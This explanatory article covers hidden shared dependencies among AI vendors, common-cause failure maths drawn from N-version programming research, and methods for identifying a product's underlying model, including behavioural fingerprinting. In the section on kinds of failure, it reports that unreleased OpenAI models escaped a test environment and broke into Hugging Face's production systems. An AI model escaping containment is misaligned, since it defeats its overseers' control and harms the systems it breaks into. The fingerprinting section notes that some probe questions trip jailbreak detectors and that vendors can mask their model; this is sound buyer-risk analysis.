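# Hidden shared dependencies among AI providers

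## What lies beneath an AI product

A hidden shared dependency is a component that two or more AI products rely on without the buyer knowing. Many organisations buy AI products from several companies (vendors) so that if one product fails, another can take over. This works only if the products fail independently. But most vendors rent their model from another company, run it in someone else's data centre and rely on software that their competitors also use. If two vendors depend on the same supplier, a single event can stop or degrade both products at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

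Such overlap is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, though some Chinese developers run their own models. Excluding those developers, a buyer who chose one agent from each of four vendors would very probably have at least two that rely on the same model family.

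### One request, layer by layer

The products that Staufer and colleagues describe in detail include HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build agents for sales and support work. Suppose an employee asks a Breeze agent to summarise a customer's history.

The request first crosses the network, where many websites place a company such as Cloudflare between themselves and their users to filter out attacks and speed up delivery. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes three systems that handle a request inside Cloudflare: one ends the encrypted connection, a second applies the website owner's security rules, and a third either returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the owner's servers. The request then reaches Breeze, which combines it with a template the customer filled in earlier and sends the resulting text to the model. A wrapper is a product whose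 main capability comes from calling another company's model.

An AI product may reach its models through a gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests to several model providers. A gateway that also chooses the model is called a router. HubSpot's Breeze chooses the model automatically, but only from OpenAI's models. A product may also use a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content. Breeze's protection layer is PurpleLlama, a set of open safety tools from Meta. A HubSpot customer therefore also depends on OpenAI and Meta.

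The model is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build products. The company that trains it and offers access is the model provider. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, software called an inference engine loads the weights onto accelerators. The engine splits text into small pieces called tokens, processes requests from many customers at the same time and computes each answer one token at a time. Accelerators are chips for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on all three, according to a company account that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes.

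The accelerators sit in the data centre of a host, often a large cloud company. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the host from the integrator, who sets up the equipment, and from the developers of chips, networking and low-level software such as CUDA, which programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. An organisation that runs the machines in its own building becomes its own host but can still depend on several of those developers.

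The answer then travels back up. A classifier may screen it, the gateway may log it, the product formats it or acts on it, and the network carries it to the employee's screen. A fault at any layer can stop or alter the answer. An agent may make this round trip dozens of times for one task.

### What shaped the model earlier

Other suppliers finished their work before the employee typed anything. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) proposes drawing models, datasets and model outputs as points in a graph, with an arrow wherever one depends on another. Three kinds of dependency matter most to a buyer.

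An AI product can depend on another company's base weights. A company can take a base model whose maker has published the weights and train it further, producing a fine-tune. 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026) reported that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and corporate legal departments, trained its legal model Tenet on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tenet still began from Moonshot's weights, although the further training changed it enough that it completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's own test.

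Training data is another shared dependency. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) compiles public reports of relationships between AI organisations, including reports that Scale AI prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those reports do not establish that the four companies received the same data, but one contractor's methods may have affected all their models.

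Finally, AI products can depend on the same teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent Claude more than 23 million user inputs between May and July 2026, that DeepSeek sent 12.1 million in 14 days of July, and that both used the replies as training data. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator is investigating. If the allegation is right, models from competing companies in two countries may have acquired some of the same behaviors, and customers could not see the connection.

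### Four kinds of failure

A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, though they come from rival companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare's engineers had changed the permissions on a database that day, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates went into a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection model needs. The file grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the software's limit of 200, and machines across the network began to fail. The worst of the outage lasted about three hours.

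In a shared error, several products give the same wrong answer. The Cloudflare incident also produced one. Some customers were still using an older version of the company's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, Prince writes. Customers who had set rules to block bots then turned away large numbers of real people. Similarly, a falsehood that a language model learned in training can appear in every product that uses the model without setting off an alarm.

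Compromise means an attacker gets in. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers download open models and datasets. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident. An intruder who altered a popular model on such a site could reach every company that downloads it.

Withdrawal means that a commercial or legal decision ends access even though the systems still work. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) described one version of this risk to prospective shareholders, which is that the government can shut the company down. If that happened, every product that runs only on Claude would lose its model, whichever vendor sold it.

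Two vendors can be independent for one kind of failure but not for another. For example, two products might both use Claude, one through Amazon's cloud and one through Google's. If Amazon's cloud fails, the product on Google's may well keep running, but if Claude misreads a certain kind of contract clause, both products will misread it. This case is realistic, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to the share-listing documents described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

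Two products that run the same model may not share every error. A bug confined to one type of chip could degrade one product and not the other, whereas a mistake in the weights would affect every product that uses them. When users complained of worse answers from Claude in 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its infrastructure and none in the model's training. InfoQ (2025) points out that Anthropic must validate every infrastructure change on each hardware platform because it wants users to get equally good answers from all of them.

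| Arrangement | Outage | Shared error | Compromise | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, two clouds | One product may survive the loss of a cloud | Both repeat the model's mistakes | Both, if the attacker alters the model; perhaps one, if the attacker enters a cloud | Both, if the model provider ends access |
| Two models, same cloud | Both stop if the shared part of the cloud fails | Less overlap, unless the models have a common ancestor | Both exposed through the cloud | Both, if the cloud company closes the account |
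| Two models, two clouds, one gateway | Both stop if the gateway fails | Less overlap, unless the gateway alters the requests | Both exposed through the gateway | Both, if the gateway company ends service |

So the question of whether two vendors are independent has no answer until someone adds "against what?"

### Why vendors end up with the same suppliers

Cost explains much of this dependence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies and must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that $121.3 billion of this goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports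 that the same three companies spent about €672 billion on land, buildings and equipment between 2015 and 2024. Very few companies can afford to spend this much, so the rest rent from those that can.

Economies of scale also favour concentration. Once a provider has trained a model, serving another customer costs far less than training another model. Switching suppliers is also expensive. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) cite the fees that clouds charge for moving data out and the reliance on CUDA among programmers who have learned to work with Nvidia's chips. They reported that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips and that three providers held nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. They considered the market for models more open, with more than 300 on offer, but only a handful of firms made them.

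SOMO looked at 12 leading AI start-ups. Eleven used Nvidia's chips, ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. If a buyer had picked two of the start-ups at random for safety, there would have been a five-in-six chance that both used Nvidia's chips (55 of the 66 possible pairs).

Cen and colleagues measured concentration across a much larger group. They squared each company's share of the reported relationships, added the squares, and converted the sum into the number of equally connected companies that would give the same result. The chips and computing part of their network has 740 companies but is as concentrated as one with about 18 equally connected companies. For models, the figures are 1,204 and about 28. Concentration has tended to rise since late 2023 even as new companies have arrived. These numbers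 are a rough guide to who depends on whom, because the researchers counted relationships in public documents rather than money and began their search from 36 model providers.

Companies also invest across these layers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon held a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper in early 2026, while also supplying Anthropic with chips and data centres and selling Claude to its own cloud customers. Deals like this can limit a buyer's options before it has looked at any models. According to research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cited by SOMO, a procurement agreement with Amazon had limited the European Parliament to models on Amazon's cloud before it chose Claude for its historical archives.

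The last cause is the reuse of open code. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that smaller companies tend to concentrate on a niche and build on open-source projects. This is sensible, since the code is free and many people have already tested it, but one flaw in a popular library can end up in dozens of products whose makers have never dealt with one another.

### Why buyers do not see it

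A buyer's contract with an AI vendor often does not name the vendor's suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. Cen and colleagues recorded, for example, that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own users. An organisation with contracts at both IBM and Microsoft could therefore be using OpenAI's models through each of them without having signed anything with OpenAI.

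Vendors may not know the whole chain either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that the parties often cannot see or control what the others' components do, or see the whole chain. In Breeze's case, Staufer and colleagues found that the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour and HubSpot cannot foresee every use. They wrote to the developers of all 30 agents but received substantive comments on only four.

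Sometimes outsiders don't know who supplies a model. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a model called Ox Alpha became popular in August 2026 with developers on OpenRouter, a gateway service, although its provider was anonymous and kept every prompt. Public records fill some gaps, but they leave out private deals, and about 80% of the relationships in Cen and colleagues' data appear in only one document. A simultaneous outage doesn't establish that providers share a dependency either. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September 2026, the first report, *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), gave no cause.

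Suppliers also change, so what a vendor correctly said about them last year may be wrong today. A vendor that selects models automatically can replace the model beneath its product without changing the contract or what users see. Cloud agreements change too. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft barred OpenAI from using other clouds, but OpenAI now also offers its models through Google's cloud.

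The check therefore starts from the products and works down. An organisation first lists every AI product it uses, notes which ones should cover for each other and against which kind of failure, and estimates how much of that protection a shared component would remove. It then identifies the model behind each product, traces any fine-tunes to their base models, and looks for common training data, teacher models and safety classifiers. Next, it traces the clouds, data centres and networks, the accelerators, memory chips and inference software, and any gateway that the requests pass through. It also compares the products' mistakes on the same questions, since matching errors can reveal a link missing from the documents. It records the findings in a dependency map, a graph that links each product to every upstream component it needs, and uses the map to decide which vendors to count as one for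 each kind of failure.

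## How much protection a shared component removes

Suppose an organisation buys from two AI vendors, each of which is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. It uses the first vendor and switches to the second when the first fails. If the outages are independent, both vendors are down 0.0025% of the time (0.5% of 0.5%), or about 13 minutes a year. A third such vendor would cut the shared downtime to about four seconds a year.

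Multiplying the two vendors' downtime percentages is correct only if an outage at one doesn't make an outage at the other more likely. A shared component does make it more likely, and even a fairly reliable one can increase the time both vendors are down from minutes to hours.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often a safety system and its backup will fail together. One of their simplest tools is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into two groups. A share called beta (β) comes from common causes that stop every component at once. The remaining failures are the component's own and happen independently. If each vendor is down for a fraction p of the time, then:

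joint downtime = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the time lost to common causes, and the second is the time when separate failures happen to overlap. With p at 0.5% and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.05% and the second is about 0.002%. The two vendors are therefore down together about 0.052% of the time, or 4.6 hours a year, about 20 times the 13 minutes.

| β | Two vendors: both down, per year | Three vendors: all down, per year |
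|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.5 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 | 44 hours | 44 hours |

When β is 0.1, a second vendor is well worth having because it cuts downtime from 44 hours a year to 4.6. A third cuts it by only about 11 more minutes. The common cause stops all three vendors together, so adding similar vendors can't reduce downtime below βp.

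Even a small β can make the calculation badly wrong. The common-cause term equals the independent term when β is about as large as p, so for these vendors a β of 0.005 doubles the joint downtime. For more reliable vendors, an even smaller β would double it.

The model assumes that a common cause hits every vendor, which may be too pessimistic. If the third vendor shares nothing with the first two, all three are down for 0.5% of the 4.6 hours, or about 82 seconds a year. Nuclear analysts also use more detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, which separately estimate how often an event disables two components, three, and so on. For a buyer, the simple version is usually enough to show that adding one vendor with different suppliers protects more than adding several with the same ones.

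### Series, parallel and minimal cut sets

Components are in series if the service needs all of them, and in parallel if any one of them is enough. For components in series, the fractions of time each is down roughly add up: a product that needs five components, each down 0.1% of the time, is down about 0.5% of the time. For components in parallel, those fractions multiply, provided the failures are independent.

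A service that uses two AI vendors might have three components: vendor A's own systems, vendor B's own systems, and a cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) where both vendors run their products. A and B are in parallel because either can answer a request, but the cloud region is in series with both because neither can answer without it.

A cut set is any set of components whose failure together stops the whole service. It is minimal if the failure of only some of those components would not stop the service. The two minimal cut sets here are the cloud region alone and the pair A and B. The cloud region and A also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because losing the cloud region is enough to stop the service. Engineers call a component that forms a minimal cut set by itself a single point of failure.

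Minimal cut sets give a quick estimate of downtime. Suppose the cloud region is down 0.05% of the time and each vendor's own systems are down 0.45% of the time. The first cut set, the cloud region, contributes 0.05%. The second, both vendors' own systems, contributes 0.45% of 0.45%, or about 0.002%. The total is 0.052%, the same as before, because the cloud region causes a tenth of each vendor's downtime. In this example, β is the share of a vendor's downtime that comes from shared components. If two vendors shared one of five equally reliable components, β would be 0.2 and both would be down at the same time for about 8.9 hours a year.

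The cut sets depend on the kind of failure. If the organisation sends the same confidential records to both vendors, an intruder at either one can steal them. Vendor A, vendor B and the cloud region are then each a single point of failure for a leak, so adding the second vendor has increased the risk.

### Errors that need no shared part

Two products that share no component can also both get a question wrong, because some questions are harder than others. The mathematics of this effect comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that the teams' mistakes would be independent.

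Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was too strong. They imagined all the programs that competent teams might write for one task. For each input, let θ (theta) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input each fails with probability θ, and since the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives:

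probability that both fail = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average, p is the average of θ and so the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because a variance can't be negative, the pair fails together at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

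If 90% of a task's inputs are easy, with a failure probability θ of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ of 0.5, a typical program fails on 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 5.9% of 5.9%, or about 0.35%. They actually both fail on about 2.5%, roughly seven times as many, and nearly all of these are hard inputs.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the result by treating one program's failure as evidence that the input was hard. In this example, if the first program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input was hard. Because the second program receives the same input, its chance of failing rises from 5.9% to about 43%, even though neither program influences the other.

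The effect occurs even when no input causes half of all programs to fail. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and a typical program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs voting together were about 100 times more reliable than one, but would have been more than 100,000 times more reliable if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

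Voting can make a system less reliable than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a program picked at random has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely for carefully written software. Such cases seem more plausible for language models, which may all have learned the same popular misconception.

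The formula may be too optimistic for AI products because it assumes that the two programs are independent picks from the range of possible programs. Two models trained from the same base weights or taught by the same model are not independent, so they could share errors even on questions that most other models answer correctly.

Two products that fail together may give different wrong answers or the same one, and Eckhardt and Lee counted both cases. A user who compares the products will notice a problem if their answers differ, but will be reassured if they match.

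### When different methods do better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The result becomes:

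probability that both fail = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if each tends to do badly where the other does well. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each method still finds 10% of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same 10%. If the two sets of hard inputs coincide, the programs fail together on 2.5% of inputs. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together on about 1.3%. If the sets don't overlap, they fail together on about 0.11%, less than a third of the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent. The average quality of the programs is the same in all three cases.

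Littlewood and colleagues say the last case may be no more than a mathematical curiosity, because they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn against choosing a second method only because it is different. If the second method produces much less reliable programs, two programs built with the better method may fail together less often than one built with each. A buyer who adds a weak model to a strong one for variety takes the same risk.

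These results apply to systems in which one correct program is enough. In a reactor's protection system, for instance, either of two programs can order a shutdown, so the reactor is safe if one of them works. One correct program is rarely enough for AI products that answer questions. When two products disagree about a contract clause, someone has to work out which is right, and the correct answer doesn't help if nobody can. Littlewood and colleagues note that when three programs decide by majority vote, mixing methods can be worse than using a single method.

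### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar points, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, were told not to discuss the project with one another, and produced 27 programs.

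Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

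Some of the mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so training at the same university doesn't explain them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made mistakes that others had made.

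Using several versions still improved reliability in the same data. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs taking a majority vote were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average benefit is therefore a poor predictor of the benefit from a particular set of versions or a particular pair of vendors.

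The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, and from his former students. They argued that the task was too small, that 200 tests were too few and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams using six languages removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

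Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input, which are what matter to a voting system. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They added that UCLA's specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, built by a process close to UCLA's. That experiment, in which one of the critics had taken part, also found that failures were not independent.

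The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The broader criticism is partly fair, since the programmers were students and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

N-version programming was once used mostly in safety-critical engineering because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write. But if one model writes all the versions, they are likely to have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

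### Where a value of beta could come from

The β of 0.1 used above is an illustration, not a measurement of any AI service. Nuclear plant analysts estimate β from records of past failures and revise it periodically, but AI buyers have much less failure data to work from.

One way to estimate β from the vendors' outage histories is to divide the time both were down by one vendor's total downtime. If ChatGPT and Claude had each been down for 44 hours in 2025, and both fully unreachable for the three worst hours of the Cloudflare outage, β would be about 0.07. But this estimate rests on one event. Standard statistics for rare events give a 95% confidence interval from one such outage in 40 years to more than five a year, which puts β anywhere from about 0.002 to nearly 0.4.

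Outage histories are also hard to interpret. Two vendors may go down on the same day by coincidence, or because customers of the first switch to the second and overload it. The overload is a real dependence, even though the vendors share no component.

The buyer can also start from the components. If it knows two vendors run in the same cloud region, it can divide the region's expected downtime by each vendor's total downtime, as in the three-component example. This gives only a lower limit, because it leaves out any shared components the buyer hasn't found.

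The buyer can test for shared wrong answers itself by giving both products the same questions and counting how often both fail. This works well when joint errors are fairly common. In the example above, where two programs both failed on 2.5% of inputs, a thousand questions would produce about 25 joint failures. Rare errors require many more trials. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that at the reliability demanded of life-critical systems, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

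Each kind of failure needs its own β. For two products that use Claude through different clouds, β may be modest for outages but close to 1 for the model provider withdrawing access. There is little history for estimating how often providers do this, so any number for withdrawal is mostly judgement.

Since joint downtime is roughly βp, a tenfold uncertainty in β means nearly a tenfold uncertainty in joint downtime. Calculating with a low and a high value of β is safer than settling on one. Even a rough range is usually enough to test a vendor's claim of independence. A vendor that promises 13 minutes of joint downtime a year is claiming that common causes account for almost none of each vendor's 44 hours of downtime, and one shared fault lasting 15 minutes would break that promise.

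## Finding which model a product runs on

Two products that run the same foundation model share its mistakes, and its provider can withdraw it from both with a single decision. An organisation therefore needs to know which model is behind each product it uses. Reading published documents and asking the vendor take little effort and often identify the model. Technical tests take longer and give less certain answers, so they are worth running only on important products whose vendors won't name the model.

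### Three kinds of product

A thin wrapper is a product that sends every request to one outside model. The vendor may add instructions, an interface and a connection to the customer's files, but the product stops working if the model does. Two thin wrappers on the same model count as one product when assessing the risk of shared errors or of the model being withdrawn, but not always when assessing the risk of outages.

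Other products switch between models from several providers. For example, the command-line version of Grok Build, SpaceX's tool for writing software, formerly called Cursor, supports models from Anthropic, Google and several makers of open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). A product like this can keep working after losing one provider, but only if a user or the vendor's software changes the model. If most users keep the default model, they all get its mistakes. A router may also substitute one model for another without notice.

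Some vendors run a model of their own and rent another as a fallback or for harder requests, as IBM does with OpenAI's larger models. If an organisation buys such a product and keeps ChatGPT as its backup, and the vendor's fallback is also an OpenAI model, the product and its backup both come to depend on OpenAI when the vendor's own model fails. Buyers should also check what a vendor means by "our own model", because many vendors start from weights that another company has published.

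### What the vendor has published

The first document to read is the vendor's list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle customers' personal data on its behalf. European data protection law requires a vendor to get its customers' permission to use subprocessors and, if that permission is general, to tell them about changes. Many vendors therefore publish the list or attach it to the data-processing agreement, the contract governing what the vendor may do with the data. A listing for OpenAI or Anthropic is good evidence that at least some features use that company's models.

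A vendor may use a developer's models even if its supplier list doesn't name that developer. A vendor that reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud may list only Amazon, and one that runs an open-weight model on rented machines may list only the machines' owner. These lists also tend to name companies without saying which models they supply. The buyer should save a dated copy of the list, since comparing copies is the simplest way to notice a change.

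The buyer should next check the product's help pages, release notes and settings. A menu of models shows what users can choose, but often doesn't show which model searches files or summarises long conversations in the background. These sources may also mention a model that the product doesn't depend on. For example, a vendor might mention Claude only because customers can connect their own Claude accounts. The buyer should ask which features would stop working without each model mentioned.

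It is hard to know how often this search succeeds because we lack good counts of how many vendors disclose their model. The best available evidence is the index by Staufer and colleagues, who identified the model family behind nearly all of the 30 agents they covered. But those agents are prominent products that a research team studied one by one, so a buyer looking into a little-known product will probably find less.

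### Five questions for the vendor

A vendor can answer a general question about "third-party AI" without giving much away. These are harder to evade:

1. For each feature we use, which models produce the answers (name and version), and which company made each one? If you trained a model yourselves, whose weights did you start from?
2. How do you reach each model: directly from its provider, through a cloud, through a gateway or on your own machines?
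3. If your main model became unavailable now, what would our users see? When did you last run the product on its second model, and how good were the answers?
4. On what grounds can the model provider end your access, including a change in who owns you, and how much notice must it give?
5. How long before you change a model or provider will you tell us?

A vendor that refuses to name its model for commercial reasons may still be willing to say whether the product uses any model from OpenAI, which could be all the buyer needs to know if its other vendor runs on GPT. If the vendor refuses that too, it is safer to assume that the two products share a model. For an important product, the buyer should ask for a contract term that requires notice when the model changes, since a letter about the current model may soon be out of date.

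### Network and error traces

The buyer's firewall log may also show the model provider's address, because some desktop programs and plug-ins call the provider directly. This is especially likely if the buyer supplies its own API key, a secret code that lets a program use the provider's service at the key owner's expense. Most products, however, send requests to the vendor's servers, which then call the model, so the log shows only the vendor's address.

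Error messages can reveal the model provider, since a vendor may pass on the provider's own wording when a request is too long or the service is overloaded. Some products also include the model's name in the technical data that accompanies each answer. If a product repeatedly fails during one provider's reported outages, it may run on that provider's model.

Investigators should use only their own accounts and devices. They should also read the contract first, because it may forbid reverse engineering or automated testing. Trying to trick the product into revealing its hidden instructions could break the same terms. Written permission from the vendor removes most of the doubt about what is allowed.

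A chatbot's own answer is almost worthless as evidence of which model it runs on, because the vendor can instruct it to give any name, and a model trained on another model's outputs may give that other model's name.

### How behavioural fingerprinting works

Behavioural fingerprinting compares a product's answers with those of known models. It relies on models having different habits of wording and reasoning. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) demonstrated this with four small open models. The researchers collected 50 answers from each and calculated the probability that each of the four models assigned to every answer. In general, each model assigned the highest probability to its own answers.

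A buyer usually can't do that calculation for a commercial product, because it needs the model's internal probabilities. The AdaptPrint method therefore compares text:

1. A helper model writes a question on the product's own subject. A good question has an answer that follows a fairly fixed line of reasoning, such as a comparison of two products for a customer with particular needs. A request for a poem is too open, because even one model will write very different poems, while a simple factual question gets much the same answer from every model.
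2. The tester puts the question to the product and to a set of known models, called candidates, and compares their answers.
3. The tester cuts the product's answer at three points, gives each candidate the part before the cut and asks it to continue. The candidate that runs the same model should continue in much the same way as the product did.
4. The tester asks the product and the candidates a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange included, and compares those answers too.
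5. A program scores each pair of answers for similarity of meaning and of wording. The wording score is the number of short word sequences that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. The candidate with the highest total is the likely match.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models using 18 system prompts, the hidden instructions that a vendor adds to each request. The prompts gave the models roles such as shopping assistant, museum guide and medical adviser. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint picked the right model from 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases and included it in its top five in 92.1%. With only one starting question, it picked the right model in between 56% and 66% of cases. Li and colleagues also ran three earlier methods and checked how many of each method's questions a filter for off-topic requests would block.

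| Method | Right model ranked first | Questions blocked as off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 3 of 54 |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 112 of 180 |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 133 of 144 |
| MET | 7.5% | 399 of 450 |

The earlier methods send every product the same questions. ZeroPrint's questions, for example, are about computer code, which a medical assistant may refuse to discuss. Four of LLMmap's eight questions triggered a detector for attempts to bypass safety rules, so a buyer who uses LLMmap without warning the vendor could set off the vendor's security alarms.

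Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported higher accuracy with a simpler test in *One Sequence Is Enough*. They asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Instead of choosing at random, each model tends to favour certain numbers and patterns. A program trained on about 3,500 of these lists identified the model behind a new list 92.7% of the time, and 97.1% of the time when it had four lists.

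That test was easier in one respect, because every list came from a model the program had already studied. Identification is also harder when there are more possible models. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier method, FLIPS, that used one query and identified the correct model instance out of 237 less than 70% of the time, although it also used a different kind of sequence. A product for lawyers or doctors may not write out 294 numbers when asked.

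### What defeats a fingerprint

A system prompt changes the tone, length and subject of a model's answers, so they may no longer resemble the tester's reference answers. ZeroPrint's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 78.2% when its references included answers collected under a variety of system prompts, although that test also had 12 candidates instead of 27. A buyer doesn't know the vendor's prompt but can collect reference answers under several plausible ones.

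Some models are also harder to recognise than others. AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 because that model often wrote very long answers, which lowered the answers' wording score even when they covered the same points. Using a different wording score raised AdaptPrint's result on mimo-v2.5 to 13 correct out of 18, but cut its accuracy across all models to 32.4%.

Fine-tuned models are also harder to identify, because further training can change the behavior that the fingerprint depends on, and a vendor's private fine-tune won't be among the candidates. The test may then return the base model, an unrelated model or no match. AdaptPrint accepts the leading candidate only when its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise returns "none of these".

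A vendor can easily disguise which model its product runs on. It can have a second model rewrite every answer, which replaces much of the first model's wording. It can also detect an obvious test, such as a request for 294 numbers, and send it to a different model. The accuracy figures above don't apply to a vendor that does either.

Tests can give misleading results even when the vendor is honest. Some services report how many tokens each request contained. Since model families split text into tokens differently, matching counts on many requests suggest that two services process text in the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test of this kind that worked perfectly on the data used to develop it. On new data, with the thresholds fixed in advance, its coverage was only 50%, and it recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess. A failure to match is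 therefore weak evidence that two products run on different models.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the paper behind ZeroPrint, acknowledges that methods that use only a model's outputs are less reliable than those with access to its weights, because outputs vary from one run to the next. None of AdaptPrint's 27 candidates was a Claude model, so its accuracy at recognising Claude is unknown.

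A buyer who tries to find out whether two products share a model by identifying the model behind each one needs both identifications to be right. If each is right 80.6% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right about 65% of the time. A strong match is a good reason to go back to the vendor with the first question on the list, but finding no match is weak evidence that two vendors are independent.

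### What happens when a provider withdraws

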